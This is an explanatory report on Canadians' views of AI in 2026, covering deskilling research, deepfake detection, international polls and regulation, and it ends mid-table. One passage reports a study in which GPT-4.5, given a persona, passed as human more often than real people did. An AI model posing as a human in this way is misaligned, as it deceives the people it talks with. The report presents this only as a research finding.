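In July, 41 per cent of respondents worried that relying on AI will affect critical thinking and problem-solving skills, and 36 per cent said it is getting harder to tell real content from AI-generated content, VOCM reported. Research partly supports both worries. People who let AI solve problems for them tend to do worse when they solve similar ones alone, though few studies follow them for long. Most people are not much better than chance at spotting AI-generated images, voices and text.

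### Why 41 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent are unworried

Both July figures are far below the 88 per cent who agreed with Angus Reid's February statement about dependence on technology and the 95 per cent who agreed with the one about misinformation. The most likely reason is the response format. In February people judged each statement separately, while in July they may have picked their concerns from a list. Without the July wording this is only a guess, but the numbers fit it. If a survey listed eight concerns and asked people to choose three, the average concern would get only 37.5 per cent, even if every respondent worried about all eight. Figures of 41 and 36 per cent would be ordinary for such a question. They would show how a concern ranks against the others on the list, and the 59 per cent who didn't choose thinking skills would include many people who worry about them but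 worry more about three other things.

If the Institute asked about each concern separately, more of the 59 per cent would really be unworried. The gap with February would then need another explanation, and the subjects do differ somewhat. People can depend on AI without thinking any worse, just as many drivers depend on satellite navigation and still reason well about everything else. They can also expect misinformation to cause society a lot of trouble while feeling sure they would spot it themselves.

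Statistics Canada has a clearer measure of the second worry. *Shifting perceptions of misinformation in Canada* (2026) reports that in 2025, 47 per cent of people aged 15 and over found it harder to distinguish true from false news or information than three years before, up from 44 per cent in 2023. Another 42 per cent found it about the same, and 11 per cent found it easier. The question was about whether information is true, which is different from whether AI generated it, since people write many false stories without AI and chatbots can write true ones.

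Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, 51 per cent found the task harder, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not finished high school. Graduates are unlikely to be worse at it, and Statistics Canada suggests that they may be more aware of the difficulty. If so, some people who report no problem are not noticing their mistakes. The same could be true of the 64 per cent who did not report greater difficulty in the July survey.

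### How handing over a task could weaken a skill

Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people hand part of a mental task to an external aid, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a search engine. People have always done this, and it often helps. For example, a lawyer who asks AI to summarize a long contract can spend the time saved advising the client.

People who use AI risk handing over the part of the task that builds the skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people learning logic puzzles, distinguishes cases by whether AI use "preserves or displaces the cognitive work needed for learning". Two students may hand in the same answer to an equation, but the one who solved it before asking a chatbot to check it has done that work, while the one who pasted it into the chatbot and copied the answer has not.

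Experienced people could also lose skills they already have. In the 1980s, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this might happen. Automation takes over the routine cases and leaves people with the unusual ones. But people stay in practice by handling routine cases, so they are less ready when something unusual comes up.

### What workers and teachers report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 tasks they had done with it and said they had thought critically about 59 per cent of them. Overall, they felt that thinking critically took less effort with AI than without it.

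People who were more confident in AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report doing so. These links remained after the researchers accounted for the type of task and for traits such as age and a general tendency to reflect on work.

Lee and colleagues asked people to remember how hard they had thought. They did not test anyone's thinking or include a comparison group working without AI, though news stories about the study often imply that AI makes people worse at thinking. Less effort is also not the same as less skill, since a spreadsheet makes adding up easier without making anyone bad at arithmetic. People who don't feel like thinking hard about a task may be happy to assume that AI will get it right, so the cause could run the other way. The sample was young, with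 72 per cent under 35, and only 25 participants lived in Canada.

More encouragingly, 114 of the survey's 319 workers described checking AI's answers against outside sources when they explained what critical thinking meant to them. The researchers conclude that people are moving from doing tasks to overseeing them. Overseeing a task still requires thought, but someone who has never done it may not check it well.

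Canadian teachers are more pessimistic. In an August 2026 news release, the Fraser Institute, a think tank, described a Leger poll in which most of the teachers who responded reported declining critical thinking skills among students. Four in ten believed that more than half of their students use AI to complete homework. Teachers see a lot of student work, so their impressions have some value, but the poll did not test students, and teachers would find it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of phones or pandemic school closures.

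### What short experiments found

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) reports the experiment that got the most attention. In it, 54 people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

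Predictably, people remember less of an essay they did not fully write, and their brains are less active while a tool does some of the work. The more worrying claim, that the effect carried over when ChatGPT users later wrote without it, rests on a fourth session with only 18 people, half of whom switched from ChatGPT to no tools. The researchers compared these nine with people who had more practice, having already written three essays unaided. The study justifies larger experiments, but it does not establish that ChatGPT damages the brain.

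Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments with American adults. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. A random group had access to a chatbot based on GPT-5 for the first 12, and could get the right answer just by asking. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and compared how the two groups did on the last three problems. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows the results after the chatbot was removed.

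| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no-AI group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out anyone who hadn't solved at least three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying. As a result, the analysis excluded 26 per cent of the no-AI group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people before anyone had used AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

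How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. But people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so some of the poor results among those who asked for answers may reflect who they were. The 37 people who reported not using the chatbot at all solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the no-AI group. Since neither group had help from AI, that difference must come from chance or from the kind of person who chooses not to use a chatbot.

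Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to instant answers, so working alone starts to feel harder. Another possible explanation is that the no-AI group had just practised on a dozen similar problems, while many in the AI group had not. Missed practice explains the lower scores well, but it less obviously explains why the AI group skipped more problems, at least in the reading experiment, where that difference was clear. Nobody lost money by skipping a problem, so people might persist more when something depends on the answer. The sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the researchers do not know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

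In a smaller experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample was small, and the quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure how much participants remembered later.

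### Evidence on lasting learning

School and university studies are closer to what worries people, because students are supposed to remember what they learn. In one experiment, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48 per cent better than the others during practice but 17 per cent worse on an exam without AI. The 17 per cent is a relative drop, so if the other students averaged 60 marks, those who had used GPT-4 would have averaged about 50. Another version of the AI tutor, designed to guide students instead of simply answering, avoided at least part of the harm.

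The students sat each exam soon after practising, so even this study doesn't show what they remembered months later. In *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5 per cent, while those who had studied without it scored 68.5 per cent. This is some of the best evidence for a lasting effect, but the study was small and covered only one subject.

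*Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers an even longer period, using millions of student interactions with a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. Students weren't assigned to use AI, so the study relies on differences in how susceptible problems were to AI and in whether students were supervised. If a change appears mainly in problems that students can easily give to a chatbot, and mainly when they are unsupervised, AI is a likely cause. Something else could have produced the same pattern, but it is hard to think of what.

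There is less evidence that people lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of procedures in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent after. The software was not a chatbot. Because the study compared two periods, a change in patients or workload could also have contributed to the drop. Still, such a large drop in a skill that can save lives is alarming enough to deserve a proper experiment.

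None of these studies measures critical thinking in general. They test fractions, reading, programming, school mathematics and medical images, which are very different from judging an argument. Their participants also had something to learn or a skill to maintain, whereas most Canadians use AI in their personal lives for other purposes. Only 5 per cent of personal users in Angus Reid's February survey had used it to help with children's homework. Asking a chatbot to explain the news, as 26 per cent had, may mean giving up more mental exercise than asking it what to do with leftover chicken.

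The worry in the July survey is therefore most justified for students and people new to a job, particularly if they ask AI for answers before trying themselves. Better design may help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of the work to a chatbot when they got feedback about their own thinking. However, a student in a hurry can switch to a chatbot that doesn't give this feedback.

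### How well people spot AI-generated content

In a typical test, half the items are real and half are AI-generated, so a person who guesses will get about 50 per cent right. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent. The ranges in the table show the uncertainty in each average.

| Type of content | Average correct | Range |
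|---|---|---|
| Text | 52% | 37–66% |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% |
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% |

All four ranges include 50 per cent, so people may have been doing no better than chance. The ranges are so wide partly because the papers tested fakes of very different quality, many of which would look crude now.

Newer tests have produced somewhat better scores for images. *How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-Generated Images?* (2025) reports the results of an online quiz run by Microsoft researchers. More than 12,500 participants made about 287,000 judgments and got 62 per cent right. They did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. But they had chosen to take a quiz about fakes and knew what to look for. Someone scrolling through a news feed is unlikely to examine images as closely, and image generators have improved since the quiz.

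Cloned voices are about as hard to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that people recognized a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. When people heard a clone and a recording of the real person, they thought the two were the same speaker about 80 per cent of the time. This matters for fraud because a scammer posing as a grandchild in trouble only has to convince an ordinary listener.

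People can do worse than chance at telling a human from an AI system in text conversations. Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality, participants picked it over the real person 73 per cent of the time.

Practice can make a big difference, though. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether AI had written each of 300 articles. Those who rarely used AI for writing did little better than chance, but the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one article. Using AI might therefore help Canadians recognize its writing, even if it does not ease their concern. Most Canadians are probably far from that standard, because the five were unusually good and most Canadian users have only basic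 skills.

### Doubting what is real

People who know that fakes are common can protect themselves by doubting more, but then they also doubt true things. In a test where half the pictures are fake, a person who called every picture fake would catch all the fakes but score only 50 per cent.

Outside a test, readers can wrongly reject more real material because most of what they see is genuine. Suppose 5 of the 100 pictures in a news feed are AI-generated, and a reader judges each one with the 62 per cent accuracy of the Microsoft quiz. The reader would catch about 3 of the 5 fakes and wrongly reject about 36 of the 95 real pictures, or 12 real pictures for every fake caught. Few people examine every picture this way. Most assume pictures are real until something looks odd, so they reject fewer real pictures but miss more fakes.

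In experiments, people do mistake real content for AI-generated content. Lavan and colleagues (2025) played people real voices and AI clones. Listeners judged 58 per cent of the clones and only 62 per cent of the real voices to be human, so they mistook more than a third of the real voices for AI. The problem extends beyond AI. Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined studies of how more than 194,000 people judged news and found that they could generally tell true from false, but were better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones.

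Labels can add to the doubt. In experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that participants considered headlines less accurate when they were labeled "AI-generated", even if the story was true or a person had written it. Requiring publishers to label anything made with AI's help could therefore make readers trust accurate reporting less.

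According to Statistics Canada, people with a great deal of confidence in the media were less likely than others to report that telling true from false had become harder. This could mean that confusion wears down trust, or that people who trust a news organization find the task easier because they rely on it to check the facts. In 2025, 80 per cent of Canadians saw something online at least monthly that they suspected was false or misleading. Some of those suspicions must have been wrong, but the survey did not measure how many.

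Dishonest people can take advantage of this doubt. Once everyone knows that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend." Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested the idea in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians regained some support when they falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation, but this mostly failed when people had seen a video. However, the researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was widely available, so the tactic might work better today.

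## What other surveys in Canada and abroad find

Other pollsters also find more doubt than hope about AI among Canadians. In national polls that asked for an overall view, the negative answer led by between 2 and 41 points, depending largely on the question.

### Other Canadian polls

The national polls closest in subject to the July survey are from the summer of 2025, when Research Co. and Leger each asked respondents for their overall opinion of AI. Research Co. does not seem to have published a repeat in 2026.

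Some newer figures come from Simon Fraser University's *British Columbians becoming more wary of AI as awareness grows* (2026), which describes a provincial survey the university first ran in 2024. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) compares countries, and Global News' *Canada's AI strategy to be released as survey suggests public trust gap* gives the Canadian results. Coletto's *What Canadians Are Thinking Before Budget Day* (2026) describes an autumn poll by Abacus Data, the Canadian firm that Coletto heads. The table paraphrases the questions because most of the pollsters' summaries don't give the exact wording.

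| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Co. | 30 June–2 July 2025 | 1,001 adults | Is AI a threat or an opportunity for humanity? | 50% threat, 37% opportunity, 13% not sure |
| Leger | 22–25 August 2025 | 1,518 adults | Is AI good or harmful for society? | 36% harmful, 34% good, 31% unsure |
| Leger | 22–25 August 2025 | AI users among the 1,518 | Could relying on AI make people intellectually lazy or weaken cognitive skills? | 46% worried |
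| Jedwab and Cukier, for the Association for Canadian Studies and partners | April 2026 | 1,700 adults | How much do people use AI, what for, and do they trust its output? | Use is growing, but many are concerned about AI's impact |
| Simon Fraser University | First half of 2026 | About 1,000 British Columbians | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 79% more concerned |
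| Simon Fraser University | First half of 2026 | About 1,000 British Columbians | Do AI's potential risks outweigh its potential benefits? | 65% yes |
| Ipsos, via Global News | Published June 2026 | Canadian part of a 32-country survey | Do AI products and services make you nervous? Excited? | 67% nervous, 26% excited |
| Abacus Data, via Coletto | Published 4 November 2026 | About 1,800 adults | What are the two greatest threats facing the country? | 26% chose AI |

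Research Co. and Leger polled less than two months apart, so events probably don't explain why Research Co. found a 13-point gap and Leger a near tie. Leger had more than twice as many unsure respondents. Among people who took a side, 57 per cent told Research Co. that AI is a threat and 51 per cent told Leger that it is harmful. "Threat to humanity" got more support than "harmful for society" even though it sounds much worse. One likely reason is that a threat is something that might happen, while "harmful" describes what AI is already doing.

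Neither poll found that a clear majority of all respondents were negative about AI. The results suggest that Canadians leaned towards doubt, but not that most were deeply skeptical, at least in 2025.

Research Co. also reported that opinion had become more negative since September 2023, based on a 4-point rise in the share who saw AI as a threat. If both samples had about 1,000 people, the margin of error on that change is 4.4 points, so the rise could be chance. Opinion moved more clearly in the other direction on AI development. The share who wanted to slow it down fell by 6 points to 49 per cent, while the share who wanted it to continue as quickly as possible rose by 4 points to 24 per cent. Another 13 per cent wanted to abandon it.

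On thinking skills, Leger's 46 per cent is close to the July survey's 41 per cent, but Leger's figure covers only people who had used AI, while the July figure covers everyone. Figures were much higher on other questions about the subject. Research Co. found that 79 per cent were concerned that AI would lead to less intelligent students, up 6 points in two years, and Leger found that 83 per cent feared society would become too dependent on AI. These results fit the idea that the July survey's response format kept its figure low.

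Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. The 52 per cent is well below the British Columbia figure of 79 per cent, but it rises to 85 per cent if the middle group is left out. British Columbians may therefore be no more worried than Americans, if their survey offered no middle answer or discouraged people from choosing it.

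British Columbians' views on AI do not seem unusual for Canada. In the Research Co. poll, 24 per cent of the province's residents wanted AI development to go as fast as possible, the same share as in the country as a whole.

### Is AI "one of the greatest threats to Canada"?

That phrase appeared on the news site The Watchdog in *Federal Budget Announces Billions to Boost AI and Build Data Centres*, where LeBrun (2026) wrote that public opinion was turning sharply against the AI industry. The original source is the Abacus Data poll in the last row of the table.

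Twenty-six per cent of respondents chose AI, which placed it second on the list, far behind Donald Trump and the United States at 59 per cent. Because respondents could choose only two threats, this figure measures how urgent AI seems compared with other problems. Someone who expects AI to do slow damage over thirty years could leave it out and still count as a skeptic about its long-term impacts.

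The question was also about AI, not the AI industry, though the two are hard to separate in practice. According to LeBrun, 36 per cent of people who strongly approve of Prime Minister Mark Carney's government picked AI, even though that government's budget promoted AI heavily. These supporters were also more likely than average to name Trump and the United States, at 78 per cent, so they don't seem to have picked AI for lack of another big worry.

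### Approval depends on the use

Canadians who doubt AI in general can be enthusiastic about particular uses of it. The best example is a Nanos Research survey for Santis Health, a health-care consultancy, in which 75 per cent of respondents supported AI assisting health-care professionals with diagnoses. Only 5 per cent said AI should diagnose patients on its own (Richardson, *Canadians embrace AI in health care, but not U.S.-based tools, survey finds*, 1 October 2026).

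Seventy-one per cent were open to AI reviewing their medical tests or scans if it meant seeing a specialist sooner. Because the country has long waits for specialists, the answers may reflect how badly people want an appointment as much as what they think of AI. Support would probably have been lower if the question hadn't mentioned a faster appointment.

The same survey found that 68 per cent were uncomfortable or somewhat uncomfortable with the health system using AI tools based in the United States. If everyone answered both questions, at least 43 per cent of Canadians support AI helping with diagnoses but are uneasy about American tools. Some may not want an American company or government to have access to their medical records, and 80 per cent of respondents wanted their health data to stay in Canada and not be used to train AI models abroad. Others may object to anything American at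 the moment, given how many Canadians call the United States a threat. Asking about Canadian-made tools, or about American software without AI, would help separate these reasons.

The results show wide support for letting doctors use AI. Patrick Nelson, Santis Health's managing partner, said they gave "a clear public mandate to change the system", but people can support doctors' use of AI without agreeing on what else should change or who should pay for it.

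Liaison Strategies' *AI in Health Care*, an earlier poll, found a similar limit. It concluded that the same person may "accept AI screening, reject AI diagnosis" and still ask ChatGPT for advice. Liaison reached 1,526 adults in May through automated calls to random telephone numbers, CP24 (2026) reported. Nanos also dialled random numbers for the May edition of its health series, according to Santis Health (2026). If it did so again for the October edition, neither poll relied on people who had signed up for an online panel.

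Trust in AI seems to depend largely on whether a person stays in charge. In Leger's 2025 poll, 36 per cent would trust AI for health advice, less than half the share who support it as a doctor's assistant. Forty-eight per cent trusted it for educational support, but 18 per cent trusted it to replace teachers. In British Columbia, 75 per cent were concerned about AI replacing medical professionals. These answers are consistent, because a doctor can catch a mistake that a patient alone with a chatbot might miss.

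British Columbians also judged AI's effects one by one. Fifty-two per cent thought it had a positive impact on how long it takes to get things done. But Simon Fraser University found that 77 per cent thought its impact on keeping information private was more negative than positive, and 64 per cent viewed its impact on how students learn negatively. To answer a general question about AI, people have to combine these views, and two people with the same views could weigh them differently.

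Canadians' trust in AI also depends on who controls it. Research Co. found in 2025 that 61 per cent of Canadians trusted doctors and nurses to develop and manage AI, compared with 40 per cent for technology executives and 38 per cent for the federal government. This could be one reason medical uses are popular even among people who expect AI to be bad for the country.

### Where Canada ranks

Countries can be compared reliably only when people in all of them answer the same questions, as they do in an annual Ipsos survey. In 2026, 67 per cent of Canadians told Ipsos that AI made them nervous, the highest share among the 32 countries and 17 points above the average. Global News reported that Canadians were also the least likely to expect AI to improve their country's economy (14 per cent) or job market (11 per cent) over the next three to five years. Canada was among the lowest on excitement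 about AI, at 26 per cent, and only 27 per cent of Canadians trusted companies using AI to protect personal data.

Canada ranks first for nervousness, but it might really be third or fourth, because national samples of about 1,000, which are common in such surveys, have a margin of error of about 3 points. Its 17-point gap with the average is much too large to be chance. The true gap between Canada and the world could be smaller, though, because online surveys in countries such as India and Indonesia mostly reach people who are more urban, educated and prosperous than the rest of the population, and these people may be keener on AI.

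Canada is an extreme case of a wider pattern. Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more nervous. It also found that many people are both nervous and excited, so nervousness is not quite the same as the skepticism in the July survey. The Canadian answers about the economy and jobs are closer to that skepticism, though they cover only the next few years.

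The accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne run another large comparison of countries. Their 2025 report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, placed Canada fourth from the bottom of 47 countries in AI training and literacy. That ranking doesn't measure whether people approve of AI.

Americans appear to be wary as well. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, published in October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said its pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In 2025, 62 per cent of Canadians told Research Co. that they wanted to slow down or abandon AI development. The figures are close, but we can't tell from them which country is more skeptical, because the polls were more than a year apart and asked different things. A person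 can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down, for instance because they fear a rival country would get ahead.

### Explanations for Canada's position

In a news release about its study, KPMG (2025) argued that Canadians distrust AI because they don't know enough about it, and that they would trust and use it more if they knew more. Leger's poll partly fits this explanation. Of the 57 per cent of Canadians who had used an AI tool, 49 per cent said AI was good for society, compared with 34 per cent of all respondents. This implies a figure of about 14 per cent among people who had never used AI. But using AI is not the same as understanding it, and a single poll can't show whether use or approval came first. KPMG also advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in identifying a problem that more training would fix.

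Fergus Linley-Mota, who directs the British Columbia research, says the survey turns this explanation "on its head". Between 2024 and 2026, the share of residents who had heard or read a lot about AI rose by 17 points to 54 per cent, and the share who had used it rose by 9 points to more than six in ten. Over the same period, the share more concerned than excited rose by 7 points, and the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits rose from 56 to 65 per cent.

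This is good evidence that awareness alone won't reassure people, but it doesn't refute KPMG, since the people who became worried may not be the same people who became better informed. Hearing a lot about AI is also a poor measure of literacy. Someone who has read ten news stories about deepfakes is more aware of AI and has good reason to be more worried, but may not understand how it works any better.

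Some experts blame the lack of rules. Shion Guha, a University of Toronto researcher, told Global News that passing concrete regulations would do a lot more for trust than the government asking people to trust it. More than three-quarters of British Columbians don't trust technology companies to manage AI with the public's well-being in mind, so they might feel better if someone else could enforce limits. But more than half don't trust the federal or provincial government either, so they might doubt the enforcement. Evidence from Europe also counts against this explanation, because the European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024 and Europeans are still among the more nervous people in Ipsos's survey. However, the law takes effect in stages, so it may not have had time to change opinion.

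Another possibility is that Canadians feel economically insecure and see AI as one more danger. Abacus Data measures this insecurity with an index of what it calls a "precarity mindset". In a July 2026 presentation, Coletto (2026) put 64 per cent of Canadians in the two highest categories, compared with 57 per cent of Americans, and 14 per cent of Canadians in the lowest, compared with 25 per cent of Americans. Sixty-seven per cent of Canadians were not confident that the government would protect people from major shocks, so they may expect to face job losses from AI on their own.

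This explanation fits Canada's last place on the economy and jobs particularly well. Opinion within Canada also varies with income, as it should if the explanation is right. Research Co. found that 46 per cent of people in the highest income bracket saw AI as an opportunity for humanity, compared with 29 per cent in the lowest. But people with higher incomes also tend to have more education and use AI more, so income itself might not explain the difference. The comparison with the United States also gives the explanation limited support, because almost the same share of people were in the most precarious category in both countries, 34 and 33 per cent. Abacus could test the explanation by checking whether people who score high on its index are more skeptical of AI than others with the same income and education.

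Distrust of the United States may also contribute, since American companies make most of the AI tools that Canadians use. Canadians' discomfort with American tools in health care is consistent with this. But this distrust can't be the main reason for their general doubt about AI, because Americans are also wary of AI, even though it isn't foreign to them.

Economic insecurity has the most support of these explanations, mainly because it matches Canada's weakest results, but no one has tested it. Much of the gap between Canada and the 32-country average could also come from whatever makes North Americans and Europeans in general more nervous about AI than people in Asia and Latin America, rather than from anything specific to Canada.

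### Did skepticism rise after July 2026?

There is no good evidence on whether Canadians' general attitudes to AI have changed since July 2026. Measuring a change would take two polls with the same wording, one from July or shortly before it and another from later in the year. No Canadian pollster appears to have published such a pair.

In Abacus Data's polls, the share of respondents who named AI as one of the two greatest threats rose from 10 per cent in April to 26 per cent in November. If both polls had about 1,800 respondents, the margin of error on the change is about 2.5 points, so chance cannot explain the 16-point rise. AI moved up the list even though the share naming Trump and the United States also rose, by 13 points. Since each person had two choices, the other threats together must have lost about 29 points.

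The rise could have happened before the July survey, after it, or both. If it was steady, about half came after the survey, but opinion rarely moves so evenly. The question's wording may also have changed. The title of Abacus's April report, which LeBrun links to, refers to threats to Canadians' "quality of life", while Coletto describes the later question as one about threats facing the country. Both versions are about priorities, so a person who was already skeptical in April could have moved AI up the list in November without becoming more skeptical.

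The other surveys that repeated their questions, including the British Columbia one, all took place before the July release. In June, Global News reported Ipsos's finding that excitement in Canada had fallen by 5 points in a year. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that the share who were more concerned than excited went from 50 per cent in June 2025 to 52 per cent in June 2026, a change small enough to be chance. These results suggest that Canadians were becoming warier before July, which makes a further rise in wariness plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

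Several autumn polls found plenty of concern, but none repeated a question from the July survey, so they did not measure a trend. *Canadians aren't sold on the data centre boom* (Kervin, 2026) reported in October that nearly two-thirds of Canadians wanted their provinces to limit large data centres, mostly because of water use and electricity costs. The health survey and the American poll on the pace of AI development came out the same month. Liaison Strategies planned to start a regular survey of trust in AI in the fall of 2026, but it had no July results to compare against, so it could only track changes from then on.

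## What Canadians want from government and what Ottawa has done

Most Canadians want governments to regulate AI heavily and use it cautiously. In 2026 Ottawa promised new privacy and online safety laws, but it put far more money into developing AI and getting people and businesses to use it.

### What people asked for in May

In May 2026, the Angus Reid Institute asked people which of two views on regulation was closer to their own. Sixty-eight per cent said Canadian governments must heavily regulate AI and technology companies, even if that slows development. Sixteen per cent would let companies regulate themselves, and another 16 per cent were not sure.

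The table breaks down answers by vote in the 2025 federal election. The last column gives the share who agreed that companies replacing employees with AI should pay more tax.

| 2025 vote | People asked | Regulate heavily | Leave it to companies | Not sure | Tax companies that replace workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,680 | 68% | 16% | 16% | 79% |
| Conservative | 604 | 52% | 30% | 18% | 72% |
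| Liberal | 641 | 84% | 5% | 10% | 86% |
| NDP | 100 | 86% | 5% | 10% | 87% |
| Bloc Québécois | 104 | 71% | 11% | 18% | 72% |

Conservative voters are the most divided on regulation, but they still prefer heavy regulation to self-regulation by 22 points. Supporters of the governing Liberals are among the most in favour of strict rules.

The Institute's question offered no answer for people who wanted light regulation, which may explain why an earlier poll found even more support. In August 2025, Leger found that 85 per cent of Canadians wanted governments to regulate AI, according to Global News' *Canadian governments should regulate AI, 85% of Canadians say*. Global News describes this as regulation for safety and mentions no drawback, while the Institute's answer specified heavy regulation and possibly slower development. Someone who wants labels on AI-generated images but no limits on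 research could support the first and hesitate over the second. In May, 68 per cent chose heavy regulation and 16 per cent were unsure, so the two polls would nearly match if everyone who was unsure wanted lighter rules, though some of them probably had no opinion. The 17-point gap is therefore poor evidence that support for regulation fell.

*Canadians Want AI Regulated — And Taxed* (Fric and Fournier, 2026) describes Canadians as "remarkably united" on taxes. That is true across parties, but the 79 per cent who agreed with the survey's statement probably overstates support for an actual tax. People could only agree or disagree with the statement, which did not mention cost, and 35 of the 79 points came from people who agreed, but not strongly. Such a tax would also be hard to collect. If a bank doesn't replace 100 clerks who retire, it may be using AI, moving work abroad or losing customers,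 and the tax office would have to work out which.

Seventy per cent of respondents also said the government should be cautious in its own use of AI because of risks and unintended consequences, while 20 per cent wanted it to actively invest in AI to streamline public services. Support for active investment was 17 per cent among people with household incomes below $100,000 and 33 per cent among those with $200,000 or more, though 59 per cent of the higher-income group still preferred caution. By the time of the survey, federal employees already had an internal chatbot called CANChat and a translation tool, and Ottawa was testing a public tool that answers questions using official information.

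### Wanting rules while doubting that they will work

In the same poll, 74 per cent said no government can regulate AI fast enough to keep up, and 14 per cent said governments can regulate it effectively. If 68 per cent want heavy regulation, at least 42 per cent must both want it and doubt that governments can keep up.

People can want heavy regulation of AI while doubting that governments can keep up with it. Most people support speed limits even though the police catch few speeders, because some enforcement is better than none. A law could also lag behind the newest AI systems and still prevent a lot of harm. Some people may want heavy regulation because they doubt governments, since slower development would give lawmakers time to catch up. The question was about governments around the world, so the 74 per cent figure does not measure opinion of Ottawa in particular.

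Passing a law may therefore not be enough for a government that wants people to trust AI. People who already expect regulators to fall behind will probably want to see them act, for instance by fining a company that misused personal data. Rules that don't depend on the details of the technology may also stay relevant longer. A ban on selling medical records without consent applies to both a chatbot company and a pharmacy, while a law that lists particular kinds of AI system could be out of date within a year.

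### Data centres near home

Asked about having a large AI data centre within a few blocks of home, 68 per cent of Canadians were opposed, 15 per cent were in favour and 17 per cent were unsure. Opposition was higher in rural areas (73 per cent) than in urban ones (67 per cent), and lowest in Quebec (61 per cent). Among people aged 55 and over, 26 per cent of men would support a nearby data centre, compared with 5 per cent of women.

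In the Angus Reid Institute survey, 67 per cent of respondents said large data centres are bad for energy and environmental sustainability, and 63 per cent said they are bad for surrounding communities. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether the centres are good (28 per cent) or bad (29 per cent) for local governments' tax revenue.

Surprisingly, 52 per cent of respondents said data centres are bad for job creation, and only 16 per cent said they are good for it. A new data centre creates at least some construction and maintenance work, so many respondents were probably thinking of the jobs AI itself might eliminate.

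Despite this opposition, more Canadians said the country needs its own AI infrastructure (46 per cent) than said Canadian control is not really a concern (25 per cent). "Within a few blocks" is a tough test, and the Institute did not ask about a warehouse or a power station for comparison. Support might be higher for a data centre on industrial land outside town. But data centres have to be built somewhere, and hundreds of people marched against proposed ones in Vancouver in May.

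### The national AI strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, two days after the Institute released its poll. *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) put the strategy's cost at $2.3 billion. The table lists the strategy's six pillars and some of its main promises (Government of Canada, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026).

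| Pillar | Main promises |
|---|---|
| Protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy | Privacy and online safety laws, and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models |
| Empowering Canadians | Free AI training, and access to AI agents for all post-secondary students |
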